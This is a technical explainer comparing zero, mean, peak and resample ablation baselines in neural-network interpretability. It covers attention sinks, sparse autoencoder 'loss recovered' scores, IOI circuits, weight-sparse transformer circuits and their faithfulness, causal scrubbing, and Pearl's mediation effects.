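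Excluding position 1 does not always remove the problem. Llama-2-7B also has massive activations at the first full stop or line break. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026), researchers swapped this model's BOS token with the token at position 16. A measure of how strongly a position acts as a sink rose from 0.0001 to 0.76 at position 16 and stayed above 0.9 at position 1, which now held an ordinary token. Whether the first token becomes a sink can also depend on training. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that a model trained with BOS always first loses its sink when the prompt omits BOS, while a model trained without BOS forms a slightly weaker sink at whatever token comes first. If the first token is a real word, excluding it may also leave out information that the task needs.

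The effect also depends on normalisation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compares GPT-2 models with and without it. In the standard models, the first token's vector is close to ten times as long as those of other tokens. In GPT-2 Medium without normalisation, the first token's vector has an ordinary length in every layer.

### Units that are usually off

Zero is a natural baseline for a unit that normally outputs zero. A ReLU neuron outputs its input when that is positive and exactly zero otherwise. Sparse autoencoder features are zero even more often, because training pushes the autoencoder to represent each internal state with few of them. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, enforce this directly by keeping the $k$ largest features and setting the rest to zero. With 32,768 features and $k = 128$, 99.6%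 of the features are zero on any given token.

Suppose such a feature is active on 1% of tokens, always with a strength of 10. Its mean is 0.1 and its variance is 0.99, so with a weight of 1 the linear formula gives a gap of 1.00 under zero ablation and 0.99 under mean ablation. The gaps are nearly equal, but the two methods change different tokens. Zero ablation changes only the tokens on which the feature is active. Mean ablation lowers the feature by 9.9 on those tokens and raises it to 0.1 on all the others, a strength it never normally has. This increase is negligible for one feature, but mean-ablating thousands of such features adds a small amount of nearly all of them to every token.

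Zeroing a feature also leaves most constants in place. In the autoencoders that Gao and colleagues describe, the reconstruction is a weighted sum of feature vectors plus a fixed bias vector, so the bias remains even if every feature is zero. But zeroing a feature that is active on nearly every token may remove a roughly constant contribution, because the feature's mean may be far from zero.

An inactive attention head does not usually output zero. Its attention weights must add up to 1, so it has to attend to something. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes work on "dormant" heads, which put most of their attention on sink tokens. Such a head still copies the sink's vector to every position. Setting the head's output to zero removes that vector, which changes the output even of an inactive head.

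Dropout also makes zero a common value during training, because it sets a random fraction of units to zero at each step so that the network learns to work without them. This encourages redundancy. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* points out that a network can become robust to dropout by copying a unit's information to several others, but that training gives no incentive to make more copies than the dropout fraction requires.

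Researchers trained small networks to classify MNIST handwritten digits, with dropout fractions of 10%, 20% and 30%. Some networks learned the true labels and others memorised random ones. Both kinds kept almost all their training accuracy when the fraction of units zeroed was no higher than the dropout fraction. Above that, the networks with random labels lost accuracy much faster. So if zeroing one unit has a small effect in a network trained with dropout, the unit may be unimportant, or the network may contain copies of it.

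Dropout also exposes a network to single zeroed units during training, but almost never to a whole zeroed component. If units drop out independently at a rate of 10%, the chance that a particular group of 64 (the width of one head in GPT-2 small) drops out together is $10^{-64}$.

### Image networks in which zero did less damage than the mean

The same researchers found that replacing feature maps with zeros did less damage than replacing them with their means in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Linear later layers cannot explain this result. A feature map is the grid of values that one filter produces across an image. The researchers computed a separate mean for each cell of the grid and ablated progressively more maps. The networks used ReLU units and, by default, batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using an average and a spread recorded during training.

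ReLU units could explain the result. If most maps are off for most images, zero is an ordinary value for them, while the mean is weak activity in many cells at once, a pattern that perhaps no image produces. Setting dozens of maps to their means would then give later layers a very unusual input. This explanation depends on how often the maps were off, which the published comparison does not report.

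Batch normalisation makes the result harder to explain. Because the next convolution is linear, replacing maps with their averages leaves the average input to its normalisation step unchanged, while replacing them with zeros shifts that input away from the average recorded during training. For this reason alone, mean ablation should have done less damage than zero ablation.

Another possibility is that the averages went out of date. They came from the intact network, and ablating maps in one layer changes the averages in the next. This could have happened in the researchers' other CIFAR-10 experiments, where they ablated maps across the last three layers. A zero means "off" for a ReLU unit whatever has happened in earlier layers.

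The use of accuracy as the metric may also be part of the reason. Accuracy changes only when a different class gets the highest score, so a baseline with lower squared error may not preserve accuracy better. Ablating one map at a time would rule out outdated averages as a cause, and comparing maps that are rarely off with maps that are usually off would test the ReLU explanation. The result shows that the mean is not always the less damaging baseline, but without those comparisons the cause is unknown.

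### The "loss recovered" score

Zero ablation also serves as the bottom of a scale for judging sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder reconstructs the model's internal state imperfectly. To find out how much the errors matter, evaluators put the reconstruction in place of the original state and measure the model's loss on ordinary text. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines the resulting score, called loss recovered, in a form equivalent to

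$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{reconstructed}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an autoencoder that always outputs zeros scores 0%. The trouble is that $L_{\text{zero}}$ can be enormous. The following invented figures assume an intact loss of 3.0:

| Loss with reconstruction | Score if the floor is 13 | Score if the floor is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 98% | 90% |
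| 4.0 | 90% | 50% |

An increase in loss from 3.0 to 4.0 multiplies perplexity by 2.7, which is severe damage for a language model, but it still scores 90% on a scale where a loss of 3.0 is 100% and a loss of 13 is 0%.

Zeroing the residual stream at every position erases even the identity of the current token, so even the lowest loss the model could then reach is high. Every position holds the same vector, and attention can only average identical vectors, so the remaining layers make the same prediction everywhere. The best such prediction would match the overall frequency of each token in the language, but there is no reason to expect the model to make it, since all-zero states did not occur in training.

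Gao and colleagues objected to the score because even a poor reconstruction can do well on it. Their largest autoencoder, with 16 million features, scored 98.2% on GPT-4. But with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. They proposed reporting this compute figure instead. Its meaning is clear, but calculating it requires knowing how loss falls with compute for that model family, which few outside researchers know for a commercial model.

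For a fixed model, layer and set of texts, every autoencoder has the same floor, so changing it affects how good they all appear and how far apart they look, but not their ranking. Comparing scores between layers or models can also mislead, because each has its own floor.

Recent evaluations still use zero. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) defines the score this way, and so does *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which replaces the whole residual stream at one layer with zeros on 1,000 held-out sequences. *ProtSAE* (2025), on models of protein sequences, uses zero as the floor for loss recovered and the mean as the reference for reconstruction error in the same evaluation.

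Autoencoders are hard to compare when they all score near the maximum. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), loss recovered on Gemma-2-2B stayed between 0.979 and 0.997 while the average number of active features per token ranged from 107 to 1,924. Two of the other measures in that evaluation come from the SAEBench suite. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin calls SAEBench the de facto standard but, after auditing it, advises against using those two measures, so they are poor substitutes for loss recovered.

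Some evaluators drop the ablation floor. The blog post *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) uses $2 - L_{\text{reconstructed}}/L_{\text{intact}}$, which gives 93% for the invented losses of 3.2 and 3.0. This score is zero when reconstruction doubles the loss. Its author warns that the score depends on each model's intact loss, so it too is unsafe for comparing models.

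## Mean ablation and the choice of what to average over

Mean ablation keeps whatever is the same on every reference input and removes whatever varies between them, so the experimenter decides what it removes by choosing those inputs.

Caples, who worked on circuits of sparse autoencoder features in Google's Gemma 9B, preferred the mean to zero because zero ablation would force the circuit to include every feature that any part of the task needs. In one task that used code, for example, the circuit would have to include the features that signal Python, which are active on every prompt. A mean over the task's prompts supplies those features, so the circuit contains only the features that change from one prompt to the next. It therefore can't explain how the model recognises Python.

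### Three averages for one task

Take the IOI prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The heads of GPT-2 small could pass on three facts about it: a name comes next, one name has occurred twice, and the repeated name is "John". Whether mean ablation removes each fact depends on the inputs behind the average:

| Fact | Ordinary text | IOI prompts | Three-name prompts |
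|---|---|---|---|
| A name comes next | removed | kept | kept |
| One name has occurred twice | removed | kept | removed |
| The repeated name is "John" | removed | removed | removed |

Suppose a head outputs 1 at a name that has already occurred and 0 at any other token. On every IOI prompt it outputs 1 at the repeated name, so replacing its output with the average over IOI prompts changes nothing. On prompts with three different names, the average at the same position is 0, and substituting that average hides the repetition from later layers. An average over ordinary text might be 0.1, which would remove most of the signal. An experimenter who averages over IOI prompts would conclude that the head does not matter, which is correct if the question is how the model chooses a name once it has detected a repetition, but not if it is how the model solves the whole task.

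Wang and colleagues averaged over three-name prompts, so their faithfulness score of 87% supports the claim that 26 heads are enough to detect the repeated name and pick the other one. The score provides little evidence about how the model predicts that a name comes next, because the averages of the ablated heads already contain that information.

In a discussion of their work on faithfulness, Miller and colleagues advised using mean ablation to find the circuit that completes IOI when the context already calls for a name. A reader objected that "mean ablation" is underspecified without a named dataset, since a mean over web text should work as well as zero ablation. Miller and colleagues agreed that their wording was imprecise.

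When Li and Janson ranked components, averaging over prompts with random distinct names instead of IOI prompts raised mean ablation's correlation with counterfactual ablation only from 0.825 to 0.833. But a correlation across more than 150 components could hide a large change in the few heads that respond to a repeated name, which are the heads an IOI circuit study is about.

Averaging over ordinary text suits an experimenter who wants the ablated model to keep working on such text. In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) tried to stop GPT-2 small from producing toxic text while preserving its other abilities. They searched the 11,611 connections between its components for a small set to ablate, using means over 10,000 samples of web text to approximate means over the training data. They selected 84 connections. With these ablated, the average toxicity score of the model's replies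 to toxic prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.280, and its loss on held-out web text fell slightly, from 4.264 to 4.180.

A second search, with zeros as the baseline, selected only 12 connections to cut and brought the toxicity score to 0.328. Zeroing probably does more damage per connection, so fewer cuts are enough. But the two searches also weighted the toxic examples differently (0.15 with means and 0.2 with zeros), so the baseline may not explain the whole difference.

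### One mean per position or one for all

An experimenter can average a component's output separately at each token position or pool all positions into one mean. Suppose a head outputs 10 at the last token of every 15-token prompt and 0 at the other tokens. With separate means, ablation changes nothing, because the head's output at each position always equals the mean for that position. The pooled mean is about 0.67, so ablating with it removes nearly all of the signal at the last token and adds 0.67 at each of the other fourteen.

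The variance of a component's output over all tokens is the variance between prompts at the same position plus the variance between the position means. When later layers are linear, the gap from ablating with a separate mean for each position includes only the first term, while the gap from ablating with a pooled mean includes both, so separate means never give the larger gap. Separate means also preserve any information the component carries about position alone, which the experimenter may or may not want to count.

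A separate mean for each position makes sense when a position has the same role in every input. This is true of IOI prompts from a single template, and of images, because a vision transformer cuts each one into the same number of patches. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) averages each component of a vision transformer separately at each position. In ordinary text the fortieth token can be anything, so separate means differ little from a pooled mean except near the start, where the first token's massive activations distort the pooled mean.

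### How many prompts, and of what length

The number of prompts in the average also affects the gap. In the linear case with a weight of 1, suppose a component's output has variance $v$ and the experimenter averages over $k$ prompts. The expected gap is $v(1 + 1/k)$ if the prompt under test is not one of the $k$, because the average itself is uncertain. If the prompt is one of them, the expected gap falls to $v(1 - 1/k)$, because the average includes the output it replaces.

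| Prompts in the average | Own prompt left out | Own prompt included |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2v$ | $0$ |
| 2 | $1.5v$ | $0.5v$ |
| 10 | $1.1v$ | $0.9v$ |
| 100 | $1.01v$ | $0.99v$ |

Averaging over one other prompt is the same as resample ablation, so its gap is $2v$. With 100 prompts the sampling error is about 1%, so a few hundred are plenty for a single component with linear later layers. The score of a whole circuit can be more sensitive to dataset size, as it is on IOI.

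Including the prompt under test in the mean can weaken or even cancel the ablation when prompts differ in length. Suppose a set of 100 prompts ranges from 12 to 20 tokens and only one has 20. The mean at position 20 is then the component's own output on that prompt. The experimenter believes the component is ablated at every position, but it keeps its normal output at the last one, where the model predicts the answer. If two prompts reach position 20, ablation changes the output there by half as much as it would if the mean excluded the prompt under test.

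More data doesn't always solve this. If five prompts reach position 20 but all come from the longest sentence template, the mean at that position contains whatever is peculiar to that template, even if we leave the prompt under test out of the average.

The cleanest remedy is to use prompts of equal length. Another is to average by role, with separate means for the first name, the second name and the last token. Counting positions from the end aligns the last tokens, but it spreads the first tokens, which have massive activations, over several positions. A pooled mean avoids the leak almost entirely because it averages over every token of every prompt, but it also removes information about position.

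### Outputs that fall into clusters

The mean is usually justified as the best constant guess when later layers are linear. When later layers are nonlinear and the component's outputs fall into separate clusters, the mean lies somewhere between the clusters, and the effect of the ablation depends on how later layers process a value in that region.

Replacing a neuron's output with its mean is sometimes harmless. Suppose a neuron outputs +1 after a double quotation mark, −1 after a single one and 0 at all other tokens. Its mean over a balanced set of quotation marks is 0, which later layers already treat as "no quotation mark". But suppose another neuron outputs 0 outside a list, 1 inside a list and 2 inside a list within a list. If half the reference prompts are outside any list and half are doubly nested, the mean is 1. The neuron normally outputs 1 inside a single list, so later layers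 would treat every prompt as being inside one, though none is.

The second neuron is a simplified version of a real one that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. The real component is in a small model trained on Python code and has distinct levels for text outside a list, in a list and in a nested list.

An alternative to the mean is the component's most common value. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) call this peak ablation in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. They sort a neuron's activations over a dataset into narrow bins and use the centre of the fullest bin. A neuron here is one entry of the vector that a head computes before applying its output matrix. They reason that a neuron has a default value, usually near zero, and departs from it when the input contains something relevant. Any constant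 would remove the relevant information, but a constant far from the default would also add noise. Most of the neurons they examined had a single peak at about zero, but a minority did not, including one in the language model RoBERTa with two peaks, both away from zero.

To compare baselines, they chose attention neurons at random and ablated more and more of them, in three language models and one vision transformer (ViT). These are the percentages of correct predictions with half of the neurons ablated, averaged over three random selections:

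| Model | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Best resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 55.05 | 44.54 | 42.39 | 41.77 | 29.90 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.05 | 51.30 | 49.71 | 48.03 | 27.01 |
| RoBERTa Large | 73.04 | 52.55 | 51.10 | 48.69 | 24.83 |
| ViT Base | 80.32 | 47.72 | 48.65 | 48.65 | 39.29 |

Peak ablation did the least damage in all three language models, but it beat mean ablation by only one or two points. That lead was about as large as the spread between random selections in OPT and RoBERTa, and clearly larger in Mistral. In the vision transformer, the three constants (zero, mean and peak) were indistinguishable. With 90% of neurons ablated, peak ablation kept a small lead in OPT and Mistral but did much worse than the other two constants in RoBERTa, with 6.37% correct against 10.46% for the mean and 11.20% for zero. Resampling did badly partly because the donor inputs were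 random characters, random tokens, machine-generated text or random pixels.

We can conclude little from these results about neurons with clustered outputs. For a neuron with one symmetric peak, the peak and the mean are nearly the same value, and Pochinkov and colleagues did not report the clustered neurons separately. In theory the peak could be worse for those. If a neuron outputs $+c$ on half the inputs and $-c$ on the other half, the peak is one of these two values. Replacing every output with $+c$ gives a squared error of 0 on half the inputs and $4c^2$ on the rest, an average of $2c^2$. Replacing every output with the mean, 0, gives an average of $c^2$. So the peak is better only if an unfamiliar midpoint disturbs later layers more than a familiar wrong value does. When many neurons are ablated together, setting each to its most common value may also produce a combination that never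 occurs.

### Mean ablation in weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI's study of weight-sparse transformers, published in November 2025, relies heavily on mean ablation. Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron connects to few others and circuits should be easier to read. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark.

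For each task, a search looks for the smallest set of components, the circuit, that brings the task loss down to a target, normally 0.15. Every other component is frozen at its mean over the pretraining data, at every token of every prompt. Because that data is all Python, the means already carry the information that the text is Python, but anything that distinguishes the task from other code has to come from the circuit. Means over the much more varied training text of a model like Gemma would not carry the information that the text is Python.

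The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those the same search found in ordinary dense models with a similar pretraining loss. The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In an early MLP block, one neuron is active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where that value determines the prediction.

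Gao and colleagues tested whether the circuits were enough and whether the model needed them. The model still reached the target loss when they mean-ablated everything outside a circuit, and its task loss rose severely when they ablated only the circuit. The first result is a little weaker because the pruned models were often badly calibrated, so the researchers fitted a scale and a shift to the final logits before measuring the loss. They say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

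They also set out three objections to mean ablation, which they take from *Causal scrubbing*, and reply to each:

- Mean ablation can put the model in an unnatural, off-distribution state. Their reply is that this matters only if the circuit depends on the ablated components, and that even then an unnatural state should hurt performance much more often than help it.
- It can affect measured performance unpredictably. They accept that it may add noise to the score, but expect the noise to make circuits look worse on average.
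- It removes variation that the model may depend on. To make this less likely to be a serious problem, they point to the test in which ablating the circuit destroys performance.

The first two replies would be convincing for a circuit chosen in advance. But the search tries many combinations of ablated components and keeps those with a low loss. If an unnatural state helps in even a small fraction of combinations, the search will tend to find those combinations. The reply to the third objection is also incomplete, because showing that the model needs the circuit doesn't show that it needs nothing else.

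Gao and colleagues don't claim that the circuits are fully faithful. Causal scrubbing requires, among other things, that an irrelevant component can take any value it has on the pretraining data without harm. Mean ablation tests only one value, so passing it is a weaker result. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found the full condition "much harder to satisfy", but they give no figures.

A likely reason is that mean ablation removes variation that competes with the circuit's effect on the logits. In the intact model, many components push the logits toward the correct answer, while others add variation unrelated to the task. A small circuit keeps only part of the helpful push, but without the unrelated variation, even a weak push decides the answer. Resampling restores that variation at its usual strength, which can outweigh the circuit's effect. On this explanation, the circuit contains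 components that do contribute to the answer, but too few to produce it under normal conditions.

Gao and colleagues also tried taking replacement values from a matched prompt. Good scores were easier to reach this way than with mean ablation, but the circuits were less satisfying. In a task about whether a variable holds a set or a string, both prompts of a pair use the same variable name. The replacement values therefore contain the name, and the search leaves out the part of the model that copies it. A mean over the pretraining data contains no particular name, so the circuit has to include the copying.

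### Are the circuits faithful?

In the Anthropic Fellows Program blog post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori reproduced the main result on small models trained on children's stories and found evidence that the search can produce circuits that the model doesn't use.

The first test used a nonsensical task. After a prompt such as "when rita went to the woods," the required next word was "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. The search found about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". These nodes passed a test of whether the circuit is enough to do the task. A test of whether the model needs the circuit would catch this case, because the intact model cannot do the task and so has no ability to lose.

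Drori also examined circuits for real tasks. In the intact model, one head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit for choosing a pronoun contains this head but none of the parts that control where it attends, so it attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the search kept only channels that are nearly inactive on words other than names. In another circuit, a node that is positive on male names in the intact model became negative on female names after pruning, so anyone who studied only the pruned circuit would misdescribe the node.

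The most telling result comes from testing circuits on prompts outside the set used to find them. In a simplified IOI task, the model had to continue sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". Every prompt in the search set had one male and one female name, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second name's gender. The intact model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, which rules out the second method. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, so they used the second method, which the model does not use.

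Normalisation may be part of the problem. Freezing many components reduces the norm of the residual stream, and the final normalisation step then scales up what remains, so a small contribution towards the right answer becomes a large one. When Drori held the normalisation factors at their values in the intact model, the circuits became much larger. They also generalised better to same-gender prompts in one model but worse in a smaller one, so this is at best a partial solution.

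OpenAI used mean ablation, but Drori used zero ablation because it usually gave much smaller circuits for the same loss. One commenter was surprised by this difference in size and reported generally finding smaller circuits with mean ablation. Drori later wrote that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though the one for choosing a pronoun would have taken about 100 nodes. The results therefore do not directly show that OpenAI's circuits are unfaithful. Drori criticizes the method for extracting circuits, not the training of models with sparse weights.

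OpenAI's study also contains evidence that the search can find circuits the intact model uses. The circuit for closing nested lists counts open brackets by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The unpruned model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Putting extra unmatched brackets in a comment before the list caused the opposite error in the unpruned model. A circuit invented by the search would be unlikely to predict errors that the intact model makes on new kinds of input. But the researchers studied only this circuit and two others by hand, and they chose all three for their apparent simplicity.

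The worry about searching probably applies to mean ablation as well as zero ablation. Another commenter on Drori's post reported similar behaviour in a different kind of model graph. With enough components to choose from, a search can ablate important ones whose effects cancel to produce the right answer, with either baseline. The commenter proposed letting an adversary choose which components outside the circuit to ablate, so that one convenient combination isn't enough to pass the test. The adversary would have to make one choice for a whole batch of prompts, since otherwise it could exploit noise to break even a faithful circuit.

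Zhang built some of these lessons into a study of vision transformers. Each circuit had to match the model's own decisions, because training it on the correct labels would reward it for fixing the model's mistakes. Zhang also stopped normalisation from amplifying the remaining signal beyond its level in the intact model, and compared circuits that reproduced their models equally well. Removing 70% or 90% of a trained model's weights did not make its circuits smaller. The dense model's circuits contained 15.0% of its components, and the pruned models' circuits contained 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more. This does not contradict OpenAI's result, because Zhang pruned a trained dense model, while OpenAI trained its models to be sparse.

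The choice of baseline had some influence on Zhang's comparison of pruned and dense models. Pruned models lose more accuracy than dense ones when Zhang mean-ablates random components, so mean ablation could itself have made the pruned models' circuits larger. Zhang also tested 20 of the 100 image classes using outputs from other images instead of means. A model with 70% of its weights removed still had larger circuits than the dense model, but for a model with 90% removed, the difference was no longer distinguishable from zero.

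## Resample ablation and matched prompts

Resample ablation gives a component a value that it does produce in normal use, which is not always true of zero or a mean. Researchers use the name for three procedures that differ in how they choose the donor, the other input that supplies the value:

- An independent donor comes at random from the reference distribution. It shares with the input only what all the reference inputs have in common.
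- A matched donor is a copy of the input with one detail changed, such as a name. This is counterfactual ablation.
- A conditional donor comes at random from the inputs that put the rest of the network in the same state as the input under test. Only the component's own output can differ.

Li and Janson point out that a matched donor, unlike an independent one, can preserve some information about the input, because the experimenter builds the donor from the input. For example, if the experimenter always replaces the right name with the wrong one, the replacement value reliably identifies the wrong name, and reversing it would recover the right one.

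Researchers have used conditional donors mainly on a model's inputs, for instance to replace a pixel with a value that fits the surrounding patch of image. Inside a network, these donors work badly because, as Li and Janson observe, one can usually work out a neuron's value almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so the donor returns nearly the value it was meant to replace. In the linear case with a weight of 1, the gap is twice the variance that remains in the component once the rest of the state is known, which is close to zero for almost any component, however much the network relies on it. A more useful version requires the donor to match the input on only one stated feature, as in causal scrubbing, described below.

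### One prompt and five donors

This example uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", with a logit difference of 3.5 in favour of "Mary", and two invented attention heads. A name head adds 2 to the logit of the correct name. A position head signals whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use that signal to avoid the repeated name. The table shows the result of replacing each head's output with its output on five donor prompts, assuming that no other component changes its direct contribution when the name head is ablated.

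| Donor | Logit difference after replacing the name head | Signal from the position head |
|---|---|---|
| When Kate and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ring to | 1.5 | second (changed) |
| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary bought flowers for | −0.5 | second (changed) |
| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary bought flowers for | −0.5 | first (unchanged) |
| When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice bought flowers for | 1.5 | first (unchanged) |
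| When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for | 1.5 | none |

The Kate and Tom prompt is an independent donor, and the other four are matched. With Kate and Tom, the name head adds 2 to "Kate" instead of "Mary", so the logit difference falls by 2. With either donor that makes "John" the right answer, the head adds 2 to "John" instead of "Mary", so the difference falls by 4.

The position head appears to do nothing when the donor is the Alice and Bob prompt, because the repeated name comes first in both sentences. Heimersheim and Nanda give a similar list of donors for this task and conclude more generally that the method detects only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. They advise making small changes to the prompt to find out what a component does, and confirming a finished circuit with donors that vary everything the circuit is supposed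 to use.

About half of the prompts in a balanced set repeat the first name, so about half of independent donors would leave the position head's signal unchanged. Using one donor per prompt therefore gives a noisy measurement, and the experimenter has to average over many donors.

### The argument for resampling

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, set out the case against zero and mean ablation in *Causal scrubbing*. Their argument runs as follows:

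1. When researchers say that a component does not matter for some behaviour, they do not mean that the network makes no use of its output. If that were so, enormous numbers could replace the output without harm, and in real networks they would destroy the behaviour.
2. What researchers mean is that the output contains no information about the particular input that helps with the task. The network may still need the output to have its usual size and its usual spread of values.
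3. A test of that claim should therefore break the connection between the output and the input, and leave the spread of values as it is.
4. The component's output on a randomly chosen input has the right spread and no connection to the present input.
5. Zero and mean ablation break the connection but also change the spread. They test a slightly different network, so they may show an effect when the claim is true, or no effect when it is false.

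The argument is sound if one accepts the second step, which defines "does not matter." An experimenter who wants to know whether the network needs a component's constant output is using a different definition, and resampling does not test for this because it leaves that constant in place.

The fourth step is also weaker than it looks, because a random donor preserves the distribution of one component's values but not their relation to the other components' values.

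### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing extends the same reasoning from one component to a whole explanation of a network. If a hypothesis implies that some difference between two inputs does not affect a part of the network, then swapping that part's output between those inputs should not change the network's performance.

Suppose the input is a list of three numbers, and the hypothesis is that one component only checks whether the first number is greater than 3. The lists (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both pass this check, so the experimenter may swap the component's outputs on the two lists. If the hypothesis is that a component checks the second number in the same way, the experimenter may not swap its outputs, because only 6 is greater than 3. If the hypothesis gives a component no role, the experimenter may use its output from any list. The method makes all the permitted replacements at once,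 working backwards from the model's output to its input, so each replacement is itself computed from further replacements.

The Redwood researchers tried this on a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. They scored hypotheses on a scale where 100% is the intact model's loss and 0% is the loss with randomly shuffled labels. Their full hypothesis, which specified three attention heads and where each gets its information, recovered 72% of the performance. Two versions that left out part of this description recovered 88% and 84%. A more detailed hypothesis permits more exchanges, so it has more ways to fail.

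They also studied how a two-layer model continues a repeated sequence by copying what came next the last time. The usual simple explanation recovered only 35%. Letting information take several more routes through the model raised this to 86%.

Such scores are hard to interpret. One author later regretted having believed they knew how to interpret them, and proposed judging explanations by whether they help with a practical task, such as constructing inputs that fool the model. Even a high score doesn't prove a hypothesis, because a hypothesis about the wrong feature will pass if that feature always accompanies the right one in the data. On the indirect object task, a hypothesis that ignores the heads that reduce support for the right answer may score too well, because resampling scrambles those heads' contributions.

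The method also needs suitable donors. If a hypothesis concerns texts in which a particular first name appears at three positions, each time followed by a particular surname, the dataset may contain only one such text, leaving nothing to exchange it with.

### Realistic values in unrealistic combinations

Suppose that two heads in the intact model both signal which name is repeated, and that they always agree. If an experimenter replaces one head's output with its output on another prompt, later layers can receive "John" from one head and "Tom" from the other. Each signal is realistic by itself, but the combination never occurs in normal use.

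Li and Janson think this problem affects nearly every intervention on a network's internal state, because internal values are so closely related. They consider a new combination harmful when the replacement inserts false information, which they call spoofing. The combination makes no difference if later layers treat the replacement and the original the same way. Matched donors reduce the risk of conflicting signals, because a donor that shares most of its words with the input also produces similar values in most components.

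Causal scrubbing produces far stranger combinations, and the test of the full hypothesis about brackets mixed values from up to 51 inputs in a single run. The Redwood researchers took the loss of performance as a sign that the hypothesis was subtly wrong, which fits their view that a hypothesis is incomplete if it leaves out a correlation the network needs. But a reader who only wants to know whether the three heads account for most of the performance can't tell how much of the missing 28% comes from mistakes about those heads and how much from the mixing. The Redwood researchers also warn that mixing can make a hypothesis look better than it is, because scrambling correlated values can reduce harmful noise.

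Resample ablation also introduces the donor prompt's own answer. In the table above, the name head stops pushing the model towards "Mary" and instead pushes it towards "Kate" or "John". When the donor's answer is "Kate", the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" does not capture this new push. KL divergence does, because raising the logit of "Kate" by 2 multiplies its odds against any unaffected token by about 7.4. When the donor's answer is "John", the logit difference captures the full push and the measured effect doubles, so the fall of 4 overstates the name head's normal contribution. The three-name prompt avoids this particular problem because it has no single right answer, although a real name head might still favour one of its names.

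### Prompts that do not line up

The experimenter must choose which token position in the donor supplies the replacement for each position in the input. This is easy if the two prompts have the same number of tokens and differ in only one token. Li and Janson note that counterfactual ablation of text relies heavily on such pairs, which may be difficult or impossible to construct for some tasks.

Negation is a simple example of how prompts can become misaligned. "The film was not good" has one more word than "The film was good", so "not" falls in the position of "good", and every later word is shifted by one. Replacing "The film was good" with "The film was very good" restores the alignment, but the prompts then differ in emphasis as well as negation.

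When two prompts have the same words in a different order, such as "Yesterday the team won" and "The team won yesterday", copying outputs position by position gives each word the output computed for another. Misspellings often change the number of tokens, because tokenizers tend to break an unfamiliar string into more pieces than a common word.

Even simple tasks require some filtering of prompts. For an arithmetic experiment, Zhang and Nanda used no number above 250, since large numbers split into several tokens. For a task about years, they kept only years that split into two two-digit tokens. A result from the remaining prompts may not hold for the ones the filter removed.

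The same difficulty arises with independent donors unless all the prompts have equal length. The Kate and Tom prompt is one word longer than the John and Mary prompt, so the table above matches last word to last word. Ablating only at positions with a clear role, such as the last token, avoids most of this difficulty but does not measure the component's effect at other positions.

### Controlled and natural effects

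Statisticians faced the same choice of replacement value earlier, in mediation analysis, which studies causes that affect an outcome both directly and through an intermediate variable, the mediator. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first presented in 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works.

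In a network, the prompt is the cause, a component's output is the mediator and the model's prediction is the outcome. Let $x$ be the prompt under test and $x'$ the donor, and let $Y(x, a)$ be the measured output on prompt $x$ with component $A$ set to $a$. Pearl's definitions then become:

| Effect of changing $x$ to $x'$ | Definition |
|---|---|
| Total | $Y(x', A(x')) - Y(x, A(x))$ |
| Natural indirect | $Y(x, A(x')) - Y(x, A(x))$ |
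| Natural direct | $Y(x', A(x)) - Y(x, A(x))$ |
| Controlled direct | $Y(x', a) - Y(x, a)$ |

Resample ablation keeps the original prompt and replaces only the component's activation with its value on a donor prompt. This measures the natural indirect effect, which is how much switching to the donor prompt would change the output through that component alone.

Replacing a component's value with a constant, such as zero or the mean, gives a controlled effect only if the experimenter does it on two prompts. Comparing the two outputs then shows how much of the difference between them remains when the component cannot respond to the change of prompt. Ordinary zero or mean ablation compares the outputs under the fixed value and the natural value on the same prompt, and the resulting gap is not one of the four effects in the table.

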